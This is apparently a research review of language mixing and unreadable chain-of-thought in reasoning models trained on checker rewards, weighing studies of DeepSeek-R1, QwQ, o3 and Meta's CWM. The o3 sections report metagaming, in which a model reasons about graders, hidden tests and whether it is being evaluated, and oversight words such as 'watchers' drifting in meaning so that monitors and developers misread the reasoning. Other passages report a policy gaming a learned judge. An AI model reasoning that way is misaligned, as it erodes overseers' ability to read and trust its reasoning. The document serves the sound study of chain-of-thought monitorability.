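The researchers suggest that their results may conflict with DeepSeek's report because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the token it considers most probable. If a model gives a 1% chance of switching language at each of 100 points in a solution, greedy decoding never switches, but sampling at a temperature of 1, as DeepSeek did during training, produces at least one switch in about 63% of solutions. Both reports could therefore be correct if DeepSeek-R1-Zero's switches were mostly low-probability choices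 that sampling sometimes picked.

This explanation is limited because DeepSeek-R1 also used greedy decoding. For it to mix languages more under greedy decoding, switching languages must have become its most probable choice at some points. Mixing would then have been more ingrained in DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek had trained it to stay in one language.

The choice of problems may also matter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero solved 95.9% of MATH500 in DeepSeek's own tests, so these problems were easy for it, and other work finds more mixing on harder ones. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. As the puzzles grew from two characters to eight, most models spread their reasoning over more languages. They found the same pattern in mathematics, using a measure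 of mixing on which 0 means that all the reasoning was in one language. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning) scored 0.11 on elementary problems, 0.32 on high school problems and 0.39 on college problems. They didn't test DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and nobody has published a count of its mixing on hard problems with ordinary sampling.

The Li data also suggest that DeepSeek-R1-Zero occasionally writes long passages in the other language. On Chinese prompts, English made up 0.82% of its output, compared with 0.38% for DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched languages fewer times. A few responses written entirely in English would be enough to produce this, and the counting rule would find no switches in them.

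### Longer responses and different histories

The stage comparison also mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of length, because a longer response has more chances to contain a switch. Li and colleagues asked the base and chat models for long reasoning to even out the lengths, but QwQ-32B still wrote five times as much per Chinese problem as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

A rough calculation suggests that response length alone could account for QwQ-32B's higher share of responses with a language switch. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 8.8% of responses contained a switch, and responses averaged 672 tokens. If the chance of a switch per token stayed the same, 37% of 3,420-token responses would contain one, more than the 29.2% observed for QwQ-32B. The same calculation from DeepSeek-V3 predicts 10.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, close to the 10.9% that Li and colleagues found.

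Response length explains only part of the language mixing. Length alone predicts a rate of 13.7% for DeepSeek-R1, half the real figure, and 19.5% for QwQ-32B-Preview, a quarter of the real figure. The calculation also ignores that language switches come in clusters. If training with checkers makes responses longer, it does cause more mixing per response, but through length rather than a change in the model's tendency to mix languages.

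The usual account of language mixing relies heavily on QwQ-32B-Preview. That model's mixing rate differs from that of its successor, QwQ-32B, by 48 percentage points, a larger gap than the one between QwQ-32B and the chat model. Li and colleagues guess that the developers added some language constraint to the later version. If so, the developers' other choices affected language mixing more than the checker did.

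DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 differ in their training sequence as well as their reward. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on corrected examples, trained it by reinforcement learning with rewards from checkers, and used it to write a larger set of examples. The team then started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, fine-tuned it on the larger set, and applied another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 therefore shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning reached it only through filtered and rewritten examples.

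The distilled models show the problem most clearly. Li and colleagues put them in the RLVR group, but DeepSeek made them by supervised fine-tuning alone, with no rewards from a checker, on the 800,000 examples from which it had removed mixed-language reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version still switched languages on 21.2% of Chinese problems, up from 14.8% for its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its responses were about twice as long, which might explain the rise, or the filter may have missed some mixed text.

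Wang and colleagues also compared distilled models with the models they were built on. Average mixing rose with distillation in all three pairs, from 0.07 to 0.23 in the largest, but for Chinese prompts it fell from 0.26 to 0.09 in the 32-billion-parameter pair. The researchers used logic puzzles and identified the language of whole lines, so they would usually have missed a single English word in a Chinese line. Whether distillation raises or lowers mixing can depend on the task and on how researchers measure it.

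Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strictly controlled comparison between training stages and call their conclusion about RLVR preliminary. That seems right, because the table shows that some models trained with checkers mix languages a great deal but doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of supervised fine-tuning, response length or the other rewards in the recipe.

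### Following one model through training

Li and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect in an appendix. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and that another group then trained further with GRPO. They gave English MATH500 problems to versions saved at successive steps. For each version, they recorded the share of responses that contained a language switch, and the average reward of mixed and single-language responses.

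| Training step | Responses with a switch | Average reward, mixed | Average reward, single language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

Language mixing rose from a quarter of responses to all of them, and mixed responses received higher rewards at the first four checkpoints. This is what we would expect if training were selecting a useful habit. Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforces mixed responses by giving them more credit.

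The evidence for that last step is thinner than the evidence for the rise. GRPO compares responses to the same question. The published differences from the group average equal each type's score minus the average of all responses at that checkpoint, which suggests that the researchers pooled easy and hard problems. If the model happened to mix more on problems it could solve, mixed responses would score higher even if switching never helped. (The bias could also run the other way, since mixing usually increases with difficulty.)

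The samples also look small. All the figures are consistent with 128 responses per checkpoint, which would leave only 18 single-language responses at step 1,200, where they become more accurate than mixed ones. Of those 18, 11 would have been correct, compared with 61 of the 110 mixed responses. From then on, mixing became universal without any measured advantage, and the average reward did not change between steps 1,800 and 2,400.

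The larger distilled models never switched languages on English prompts in the stage comparison, but this small one did so in a quarter of its responses before any further training. Either the small model was unusual or the researchers generated its text differently. The experiment shows that mixing can spread through a model during training with rewards from checkers. It doesn't establish how common this is, and it has no matching run with a preference reward model.

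### Whether switching languages helps

If language mixing spreads because it improves answers, preventing it should lower accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this by blocking all English tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview, so that the model had to answer Chinese prompts in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 91%, a statistically significant drop.

Switching languages might help in some cases. The English word "undefined" takes one token, while the two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and can mean something slightly different. Models also switched to English for technical terms, perhaps because they had learned them mostly in English. Other switches look less useful. Some models changed language completely when they got stuck, and often still failed.

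However, blocking tokens may itself lower accuracy, regardless of the value of bilingual reasoning, because a model about to write "undefined" has to continue with a word to which it assigned a lower probability. The researchers acknowledge that this may have affected their results. On 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam, the result reversed, and the model did better when it could write only in Chinese. Li and colleagues think it had learned this material better in Chinese and switched to English out of habit.

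They also tested individual switches by preventing one the model was about to make or forcing one it wasn't, then comparing the final answers. In the held-out MATH500 data, 1,699 of 2,144 switches (79%) didn't change whether the answer was right, 241 helped, and 204 hurt. Because help and harm were nearly balanced, a checker would only weakly favor the average switch.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether switching languages would help. Using it to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the Gaokao questions. Each Gaokao test set had about 24 questions, so the 2.9-point gain is less than one question on average.

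Other experiments suggest that the choice of language matters more than mixing. Wang and colleagues restricted the reasoning of three distilled models to particular scripts. Reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%, and Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles. For all three languages, accuracy was lowest when the models reasoned in the prompt's own script. For English, French and Chinese prompts, the native script was about as accurate as no restriction, and other scripts were less accurate. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing one. On this evidence, models gain from reasoning in a language they know well, and switching between languages adds little.

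According to Wang and colleagues, the Logic-RL project of Xie and colleagues (2025) found that responses without mixing were more accurate on logic puzzles. Li and colleagues object that this finding comes from a small model and a single type of puzzle. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) helps to reconcile the results with an analysis of more than 80,000 reasoning traces from three models in seven languages. Correct answers were associated with reasoning mostly in English, switches that preserved the meaning, and a more even mix of languages. Dense switching was associated with wrong answers. These are correlations, and a model may switch more often when it is already failing to solve a problem, as QwQ-32B-Preview did.

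### Reasoning that reverts to English

The strongest evidence that training on checkers changes a model's language comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025). The researchers tested three small instruction-tuned models: OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters), which learned mainly from English, and Llama (3 billion) and Qwen (1.5 billion), which learned from more languages. They translated a set of grade-school maths problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and trained each model with GRPO. They measured accuracy and the share of words in the prompt's language before and after training. The table gives results for five of the 15 combinations of model and language.

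| Model and prompt language | Accuracy before and after | Words in the prompt's language, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Qwen, Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| OLMo 2, Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |
| Llama, Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse. In the Llama run on Ukrainian, the reasoning switched to English between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy jumped at the same time. They explain that the model occasionally tries reasoning in English, this succeeds more often, and GRPO makes English more likely in the next round of samples.

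Two experiments tested the explanation. Harder problems should widen the advantage of English, and they did. Qwen kept 94.0% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on the grade-school problems, but only 14.5% when the training set also contained harder ones. Its accuracy on the Korean version of MATH500 was 46.7% after the harder training, compared with 27.1% after training on grade-school problems alone. Narrower sampling should make English attempts rarer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 during training kept 81.2% of Llama's words in Ukrainian instead of 0.3%, but its accuracy on the grade-school problems fell by about 5 points.

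The temperature result is relevant to DeepSeek-R1-Zero because sampling at a temperature of 1 gave its rare language switches more chances to earn a reward. But its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was strong in both English and Chinese, so switching between them may have brought little gain on most problems.

These experiments also test the rival explanation, because the models' pretraining data differ while the reward stays the same. OLMo 2, trained mostly on English, switched out of the prompt's language in all five cases on the grade-school problems. Llama and Qwen stayed in Chinese and Japanese, for which they had plenty of data, and slipped a little in Korean. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion about its own base model. The test is imperfect because the three models also differ in size and earlier training, and because results were uneven for the languages with the least data. Llama collapsed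 in Ukrainian but not Thai, and Qwen collapsed in Thai but not Ukrainian.

Wang and colleagues found signs of the same tendency inside the models. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into the token it most resembles. For Hindi puzzles, the middle layers of the 70-billion-parameter distilled model mostly resembled Latin-script tokens, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin script became more common both inside the model and in its written reasoning. The correlation between the two was at least 0.72 in every case they tested, but there were only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that both rise steadily will correlate strongly.

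This kind of change is drift only in a limited sense, because the resulting English may be ordinary. A Ukrainian speaker who doesn't read English can no longer follow the text, but a developer who reads English can follow it more easily. The same process seems unlikely to produce text that nobody can read.

It is also unclear whether a learned reward would have prevented the change. The study did not train with a preference reward model. It did compare GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which gave lower accuracy but showed the same trade-off between accuracy and keeping to the prompt's language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports a case in which a learned judge seems to have made language mixing worse. The training method, M-Thinker, combined a language check with a stronger model's score for how well the reasoning matched across languages.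 The policy often filled its reasoning with English and Chinese words and added enough of the target language to pass the check. The researchers think it was using its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to raise the judge's score. The judge was a learned reward and didn't keep the text in one language, but it scored agreement between languages rather than human preference.

### A jump in a 2026 model

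Most of these counts come from open models released in 2024 and 2025. The best-known figure for a closed model is for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes as a model for long coding tasks that involve research and tool use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports measurements by Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model for OpenAI. Non-Latin script made up 0.55% of the tokens in its reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

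The increase is about 34-fold, which is too large to dismiss, but the figure doesn't distinguish a Chinese sentence from scattered single characters. It may include Greek letters in formulas, depending on how Apollo counted, and it would miss a switch into French or Spanish. The models may also have worked on different tasks or written reasoning of different lengths.

It is also weak evidence about the effect of checkers. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are reasoning models too, and OpenAI probably trained them partly on checkable answers, yet non-Latin text was very rare in both. If they were trained that way, something else must have changed by GPT-5.3-Codex, perhaps more training of the same kind, longer tasks, a weaker limit on how far training could move the model from its starting point, or the removal of a reward or filter that had kept the reasoning in one script. OpenAI could tell these apart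 by running Apollo's count on versions of the model saved during training.

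## Unreadable reasoning and the dispute over its cause

Some reasoning models have written text that nobody can follow, in which real words appear where they make no sense or fragments of words run together. Reasoning that switches between English and Chinese is different, because a bilingual reader can usually follow it. Researchers disagree about the cause of the unreadable text. Some think reasoning drifts away from ordinary language by default when training rewards only the outcome. Others blame the text a model was trained on before reinforcement learning, or faults in particular training runs. In one well-known case, the cause was probably a fault in the server running the model.

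### DeepSeek-R1 on two servers

The main evidence of unreadable reasoning outside OpenAI's models came from *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought* (2025), by Arun Jose. Jose gave reasoning models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and removed the answer choices to make them harder. DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to follow, with higher scores for less legible reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.30, DeepSeek-R1-Zero 4.59 and QwQ 3.78, while the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3.3.

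DeepSeek took several measures to make DeepSeek-R1 more readable than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so the small gap between the two models is surprising. At 0.29 points, it is only about a seventh of the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1's scores. Judging by these figures, the measures had little effect.

The figures turned out to be unreliable. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist reran the DeepSeek-R1 test with Jose's code. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so other companies can run it. All of Jose's requests in the main test had gone to one of these companies, Targon. Targon no longer offered the model, so nostalgebraist used another company, Novita.

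| Server | Average illegibility | Responses scoring 7 or more | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's test) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

The text was also of a different kind. One response in Jose's paper included "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products, thus answer a 2". nostalgebraist calls this "token soup" because it looks almost as if the model picked tokens at random. In nostalgebraist's experience, badly configured servers produce it in final answers as well as in reasoning.

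As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies stored the model's weights in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression doesn't explain the difference. The accuracy figures are the best evidence about which server was at fault. Novita's copy gave fewer wrong answers, and a faulty server is unlikely to make a model better at science. On the questions where Targon's responses averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because it uses only questions on which Targon did badly, and it did so partly by chance. The overall figures don't have this selection bias.

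Jose accepted the criticism. He said that the rerun was convincing evidence that faulty servers had contaminated his results, and that his paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. He thought the results for Qwen's models might be less affected, but he wasn't confident.

Changing the server moved DeepSeek-R1's average by about 2 points, seven times the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rerun didn't include DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If a faulty server also inflated DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score of 4.59, that model may be fairly readable. If not, DeepSeek's measures made a large difference that the original comparison hid.

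Jose and nostalgebraist also discussed whether unreadable reasoning can be useful. Of the 60 Targon responses that scored at least 7, 42 ended in a wrong answer, and nostalgebraist took this as evidence that the strange text wasn't helping. Jose pointed out that such text could be worse than clear reasoning but still better than no reasoning. nostalgebraist agreed that these were separate questions and had tested only the comparison with clear reasoning. That comparison is the one that matters for selection by a checker.

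### What a legibility score measures

The grading also adds some uncertainty. Jose had heard from other readers that GPT-4o gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, although he thought this was a smaller problem than the servers. In the rerun, for example, the three worst responses each scored 5, and GPT-4o's complaints included repetitive explanations and complex chemical notation that a chemist might have read without trouble.

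*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates legibility from coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a human would need to reach the same output. A single score for both can hide the difference. A response full of chemical formulas may have good coverage but poor legibility, while the vague plans that Yu and colleagues found in small models trained on puzzles were easy to read but left out the working.

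*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, reports that OpenAI-style illegible reasoning is hard to reproduce in open models and that AI judges are limited in how well they detect it. If a judge misses some kinds of strange text, not finding any in open models is weaker evidence that those models don't write it.

### Words that changed meaning in o3

A third-party server can't explain the strange reasoning of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, because OpenAI runs the model itself. o3's reasoning contains words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "vantage" where they have no clear meaning. A participant on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, cited charts from an earlier paper by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and colleagues, and wrote that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning about GPQA questions as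 in web text. At that rate, a word that normally makes up one in ten million words would make up about one in 170.

Schoen then worked with Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI to study when in training such habits arise. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, they followed a model through part of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model told to fix a bug might speculate about hidden tests that will run on its answer.

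Metagaming became more common as this training went on. On tests of misbehaviour, the share of responses in which the model reasoned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no such tasks. Metagaming has also increased over time in later training runs at OpenAI.

The model's vocabulary for oversight changed too. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in this training, but they became more common and more often referred to something outside the task's scenario. In a task about a treatment plant with its own safety inspectors, for example, "the watchers" might have meant those inspectors early in training, but later would more often have meant whoever was grading the model. The model also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, more often than "OpenAI" across the five tests the researchers focused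 on. It used the name loosely for things connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

This kind of drift is harder to notice than gibberish. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could find words like "disclaim" by comparing word frequencies in the reasoning with those in web text. Finding the shifted terms took extensive manual review, because a sentence such as "the watchers might check this" is fluent English. An AI judge that scored legibility would probably pass it, and a developer who read it could misunderstand what the model was reasoning about.

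The rise in metagaming and the choice of words may have different causes. The researchers think that reasoning about grading may help a model earn reward on many kinds of task, so selection would make it more common. But a model would earn the same reward whether it wrote "watchers" or "graders", so selection by outcome would not favor either word. Chance or the text the model was trained on earlier could have determined the choice.

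Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. On a test that gave the model a reason to falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The post shows that word meanings drifted during capabilities training, which Schoen elsewhere calls outcome-based. But it omits the rewards used in this stage and whether OpenAI applied a KL penalty, so it can't show which part of the training caused the drift.

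### Loops that grew after safety training

The best-known examples of o3's reasoning are loops of a few repeated words. In an informal experiment, nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of eight odd words it often uses, including "marinade", "parted" and "illusions", and asked it to work out what they meant. o3 counted letters and tried synonyms, then began producing the same words itself, writing one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row before it broke off. Its reasoning never connected the phrase it was analysing with the text it was writing.

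nostalgebraist reads this as a sign that the words carry little meaning for the model. Schoen objects that o3 might be able to use words in its own reasoning that it can't explain when a user quotes them. They agree that the exact repetitions probably contribute nothing to the answer, which would make them vestigial reasoning if they were ever useful. Schoen insists, however, that other uses of the odd vocabulary, such as "watchers", are not empty.

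Schoen at first blamed the loops on the reinforcement learning that improved o3's capabilities. OpenAI later released a few transcripts from between that training and safety training, and Schoen reported on LessWrong that loops like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer in them than in the finished model. He concluded that safety training had produced most of the loops. Safety training included supervised fine-tuning applied directly to the model's reasoning, to teach it to think through OpenAI's safety rules.

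This surprised both sides, because developers use supervised fine-tuning to make reasoning more readable, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1. Nobody in the discussion established why it might have had the opposite effect on o3. Another model with the same habits may have written the example reasoning, so that imitating it strengthened those habits in o3.

The evidence is limited because OpenAI released only a few of the earlier transcripts and Schoen gave no counts of loops in his comments. The earlier model also came from one portion of the capabilities training, so anything between that point and the final release could have contributed. The stray words appeared before safety training. Excerpts from this stage in the OpenAI post include "They can inspect vantage of conversation" and a reference to a reward that "makes illusions". Safety training seems to have strengthened a tendency the model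 already had.

### Shorthand that saves no tokens

Other strange text looks more like hurried notes. The blogger 1a3orn studied the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, a later DeepSeek model, on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model wrote mostly complete sentences early in a response, but later it dropped verbs and spaces, used forms of "be" less often, and occasionally inserted a Chinese phrase such as the one for "at least". DeepSeek trained this model with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language, so the clipped style looks at first like a code the model invented to save tokens.

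If so, it was a poor one. At one point the model abbreviated the animals' names, but "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two. "Cat", "Bird" and their abbreviations are all one token each. When 1a3orn took a passage of reasoning that used such abbreviations and wrote the words out in full, it shrank from 92 tokens to 89.

1a3orn thinks DeepSeek-V3.2 was imitating human shorthand, because language models learn from a great deal of text in which people abbreviate to save letters. A Chinese phrase in one response also suggests imitation. It contains a wrong character that is pronounced the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically and pick the wrong character from the list. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from people who did.

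This is good evidence about where the style came from, but weaker evidence about why the model used it so much. Dropping a verb or an article does save a token, even if shortening "Dog" doesn't. A length penalty could make a whole note-taking style more common, including the abbreviations that save nothing, because the style saves tokens on average. 1a3orn's token counts also come from one model's reasoning on one kind of puzzle.

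The shorthand is also much easier to read than o3's loops. A reader who knows that "Dg" means "Dog" can follow every step, and 1a3orn argues that new notation or jargon doesn't amount to a new language. Schoen agrees that models aren't inventing one, but compares the drift to private notes that change over time until only their writer can read them. Such notes can consist entirely of ordinary words and still be useless to someone checking them for signs of misbehaviour.

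### Gibberish that passed the tests

The dispute also drew on *CWM* (2025), Meta's paper on an open model for writing code. This was the only case in the dispute where a developer outside OpenAI described reinforcement learning that reinforced gibberish. According to a passage Schoen quoted, gibberish usually earns less reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase later, especially on software engineering tasks where the model works through many steps, when some gibberish responses succeed and training reinforces them.

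Checkers allow this selection process. For a competitive programming problem, Meta gave a reward of 1 if the response closed its reasoning properly, contained exactly one block of code and passed all the tests, and −1 otherwise. These conditions did not cover the wording of the reasoning, so if the code passed, every token of gibberish before it received credit.

Length pressure doesn't explain the pattern well. Meta did penalize length at first, because the model's responses grew quickly. A correct answer kept its full reward up to about 8,000 tokens, and beyond that the reward fell steadily to −1 at 64,000. Meta raised the 8,000-token threshold gradually over 10,000 training steps, so a correct answer of 36,000 tokens received 0 at the start but the full reward by the halfway point. But Meta describes this penalty only for mathematics and coding problems, and the quoted account says the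 gibberish was worst in software engineering. The gibberish could also grow later in training, when the penalty would have been weakening.

Meta's recipe also included two features that might have limited drift. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, a third of the training data were examples for the model to imitate, though the weight of each imitation update was cut to a tenth. Meta also built the model's starting point in rounds. In each round, it trained a model on software engineering tasks, kept that model's best responses, and fine-tuned the original model on them. Success on a public test of software repairs rose from 30% to 37% and then 43%.

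The filtering removed bad habits that reinforcement learning had failed to eliminate, such as mistakes in editing files. *CWM* mentions keeping long responses that passed hidden tests without tool errors. A response with some gibberish in it could meet those criteria, and the next model would then learn the gibberish by imitation before reinforcement learning began. In this kind of recipe, the starting point and the reward are hard to treat as rival causes, because each round's starting point contains habits that the previous round's reward allowed.

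The quoted passage establishes that a developer saw unreadable text spread through reinforcement learning in a model unrelated to o3. It doesn't give the amount of gibberish, include examples, or make clear whether it refers to the final run or to the earlier rounds.

### Drift by default or a poor start

Schoen argues that training on outcomes produces semantic drift (a change in what words mean) unless developers act to prevent it. He cites o3's shifting vocabulary, Meta's report, DeepSeek's description of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and the solutions that Kirchner and colleagues found harder to check as training went on. He doesn't claim that loops are inevitable or that drift is hard to prevent, and he thinks easy remedies probably exist. When a model's reasoning is tidy and polite, he suspects that training put pressure on the reasoning, as he believes happened with Anthropic's models.

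nostalgebraist's position is that there is little evidence about what makes reasoning more or less readable, and that the result probably depends on details of the training set-up and the model's starting point. In nostalgebraist's reading, o3 is an outlier. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other developers write reasoning much closer to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3 or have probably had more reinforcement learning. If unreadable reasoning were the default, some other developer should have ended up with it by following a simple recipe and not caring much about readability.

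1a3orn puts more weight on the training just before reinforcement learning, when developers often fine-tune a model on reasoning written by an earlier one. In this view, o3's odd text was a weakness or a bug, and OpenAI's later models may have inherited it by learning from o3's reasoning. OpenAI's strange models would then all count as a single piece of evidence. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them. Another participant objected that OpenAI could easily have filtered out the strange reasoning first. Schoen objects that explanations of this kind come after the fact, with a new fault proposed for each new model.

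nostalgebraist has a matching complaint about default drift. If a model writes strange reasoning, that supports the theory, and if it writes clear reasoning, its developer must have applied a remedy. DeepSeek-R1 has served both purposes. Jose's results first made it an example of unreadable reasoning, and when nostalgebraist said that it was usually readable, Schoen pointed to the supervised fine-tuning that DeepSeek had added. Schoen replied that this was consistent, because DeepSeek added those measures after finding DeepSeek-R1-Zero hard to read, and he claims only that some illegibility remained.

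Both complaints are fair, because the two sides mostly argue about models whose training they can't see. But default drift makes a testable prediction about models that received no remedy, and a few such models have published recipes. They include DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though the faulty-server problem leaves its score in doubt, and the models that Hu and colleagues trained from base models with an exact-answer checker and no KL penalty. Someone could read samples of their reasoning from successive points in training and record whether familiar words had changed meaning. A starting-point theory also predicts that two runs with the same checker but different starting text should end with different habits, and that cleaning the starting text should change the result.

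The two sides partly agree about the observation on o3's safety training. Schoen takes it as a reason to stop treating the loops as a typical effect of outcome rewards and to focus on semantic drift. nostalgebraist accepts that reinforcement learning didn't cause the loops, but still finds the earlier transcripts much less readable than the reasoning of other models, including DeepSeek-R1-Zero. nostalgebraist also points out that developers applied pressure directly to o3's reasoning and made it less readable, so an outsider who sees clear reasoning in another model can't safely assume that similar pressure explains it.

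### Which explanations the observations support

Several of these observations fit every account of drift. A few count against something more specific.

| Observation | What it fits | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 wrote token soup on one server and readable text on another | A faulty server | Using that text as evidence about any kind of training |
| "Watchers" changed meaning during o3's capabilities training | Both versions of the claim, and the rival explanation | The idea that pretraining data alone settles how a model writes |
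| o3's loops grew more common after safety training | The rival explanation, through training history | The idea that outcome rewards caused the loops |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's abbreviations saved no tokens | The rival explanation, through starting text | The idea that length pressure designed the abbreviations |
| Gibberish in Meta's model could fall and then rise | Both versions of the claim, and unstable training | The idea that checkers always weed out gibberish |
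| Many other reasoning models stay readable | The rival explanation, or remedies nobody has published | The idea that drift always follows from training on checkers |

The rival explanation fits the evidence well partly because it can draw on so many factors. Its best support comes from the two cases that point to a particular factor: DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese contains a human typing error, and o3's loops grew during a stage of imitation. Neither case shows that checkers are harmless. In Meta's model, some gibberish survived because the code passed its tests, as the direct version predicts when no learned model scores the text.

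The evidence in the table doesn't distinguish the direct version from the indirect one. Doing so would require a run in which the reward and the limit on distance are both known, and OpenAI hasn't published either for o3. The experiment by Kirchner and colleagues still comes closest, because its solutions became unreadable with a KL penalty in place.

The "watchers" case also raises a doubt about the direct version. Readers comparing two otherwise similar responses would have no reason to mark one down for a sentence about watchers, since the grammar is sound and the word is common. A reward model trained on their choices would therefore not learn to penalize it. Preference reward models might well keep loops of "disclaim" out of a model's reasoning, if they scored it at all, and still let the meanings of ordinary words change.

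## Whether the reward reads the reasoning or only the answer

A reward model can directly penalise strange writing only in the text that developers give it to score. In ordinary RLHF, that is the whole response. With a reasoning model, developers can choose to score the reasoning, the final answer or summary, or both. They can therefore use a preference reward model that doesn't score most of what the language model writes.

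### What DeepSeek's two reward models read

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two learned reward models, which DeepSeek used only on general prompts. Checkers still scored maths, code and logic problems. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to judge how useful a response was to the user while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained it on the 66,000 pairs that DeepSeek-V3 had judged, all on non-reasoning questions, and kept the preferred and rejected responses at similar lengths so that the model wouldn't learn to favour long responses.

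The safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, to catch harmful content anywhere in it. DeepSeek trained it on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe, so it learned to classify single responses instead of comparing two.

| Source of reward | Prompts | Text that determined the score | What earned a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer checker | Maths, code and logic | Final answer | Being correct |
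| Format rule | All | Layout of the response | Following the required format |
| Language reward | All | Reasoning | Keeping to the target language |
| Helpfulness model | General, helpfulness set | Final summary | Being useful to the user |
| Safety model | General, safety set | Reasoning and summary | Containing nothing harmful |

The only learned reward model that read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was trained to separate safe from unsafe text. Garbled reasoning about a harmless question is safe, so this training would not have taught the model to score it low unless the unsafe examples also happened to be garbled.

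It also had little opportunity to influence the policy, because DeepSeek used learned rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage. If each step still used 512 responses, the two reward models together scored at most about 205,000 responses, compared with about 5.3 million in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. Length may also have been a problem. DeepSeek trained both reward models on text of up to 8,192 tokens but set no length limit for scoring, so the safety model could have scored reasoning much longer than any of its training examples.

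Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero is therefore a poor test of whether preference rewards keep reasoning human-like. No preference model scored any part of DeepSeek-R1's responses to maths problems during training. If its maths reasoning is easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, the more likely causes are the conversational examples it was trained to imitate and the reward for keeping to one language. A better test would train three copies of the same fine-tuned model, with the helpfulness model scoring the whole response for one, only the summary for another and nothing for the third.

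DeepSeek left learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs, and because retraining them took a lot of compute. So on these tasks it dealt with unreliable reward models by removing them instead of relying on a distance limit.

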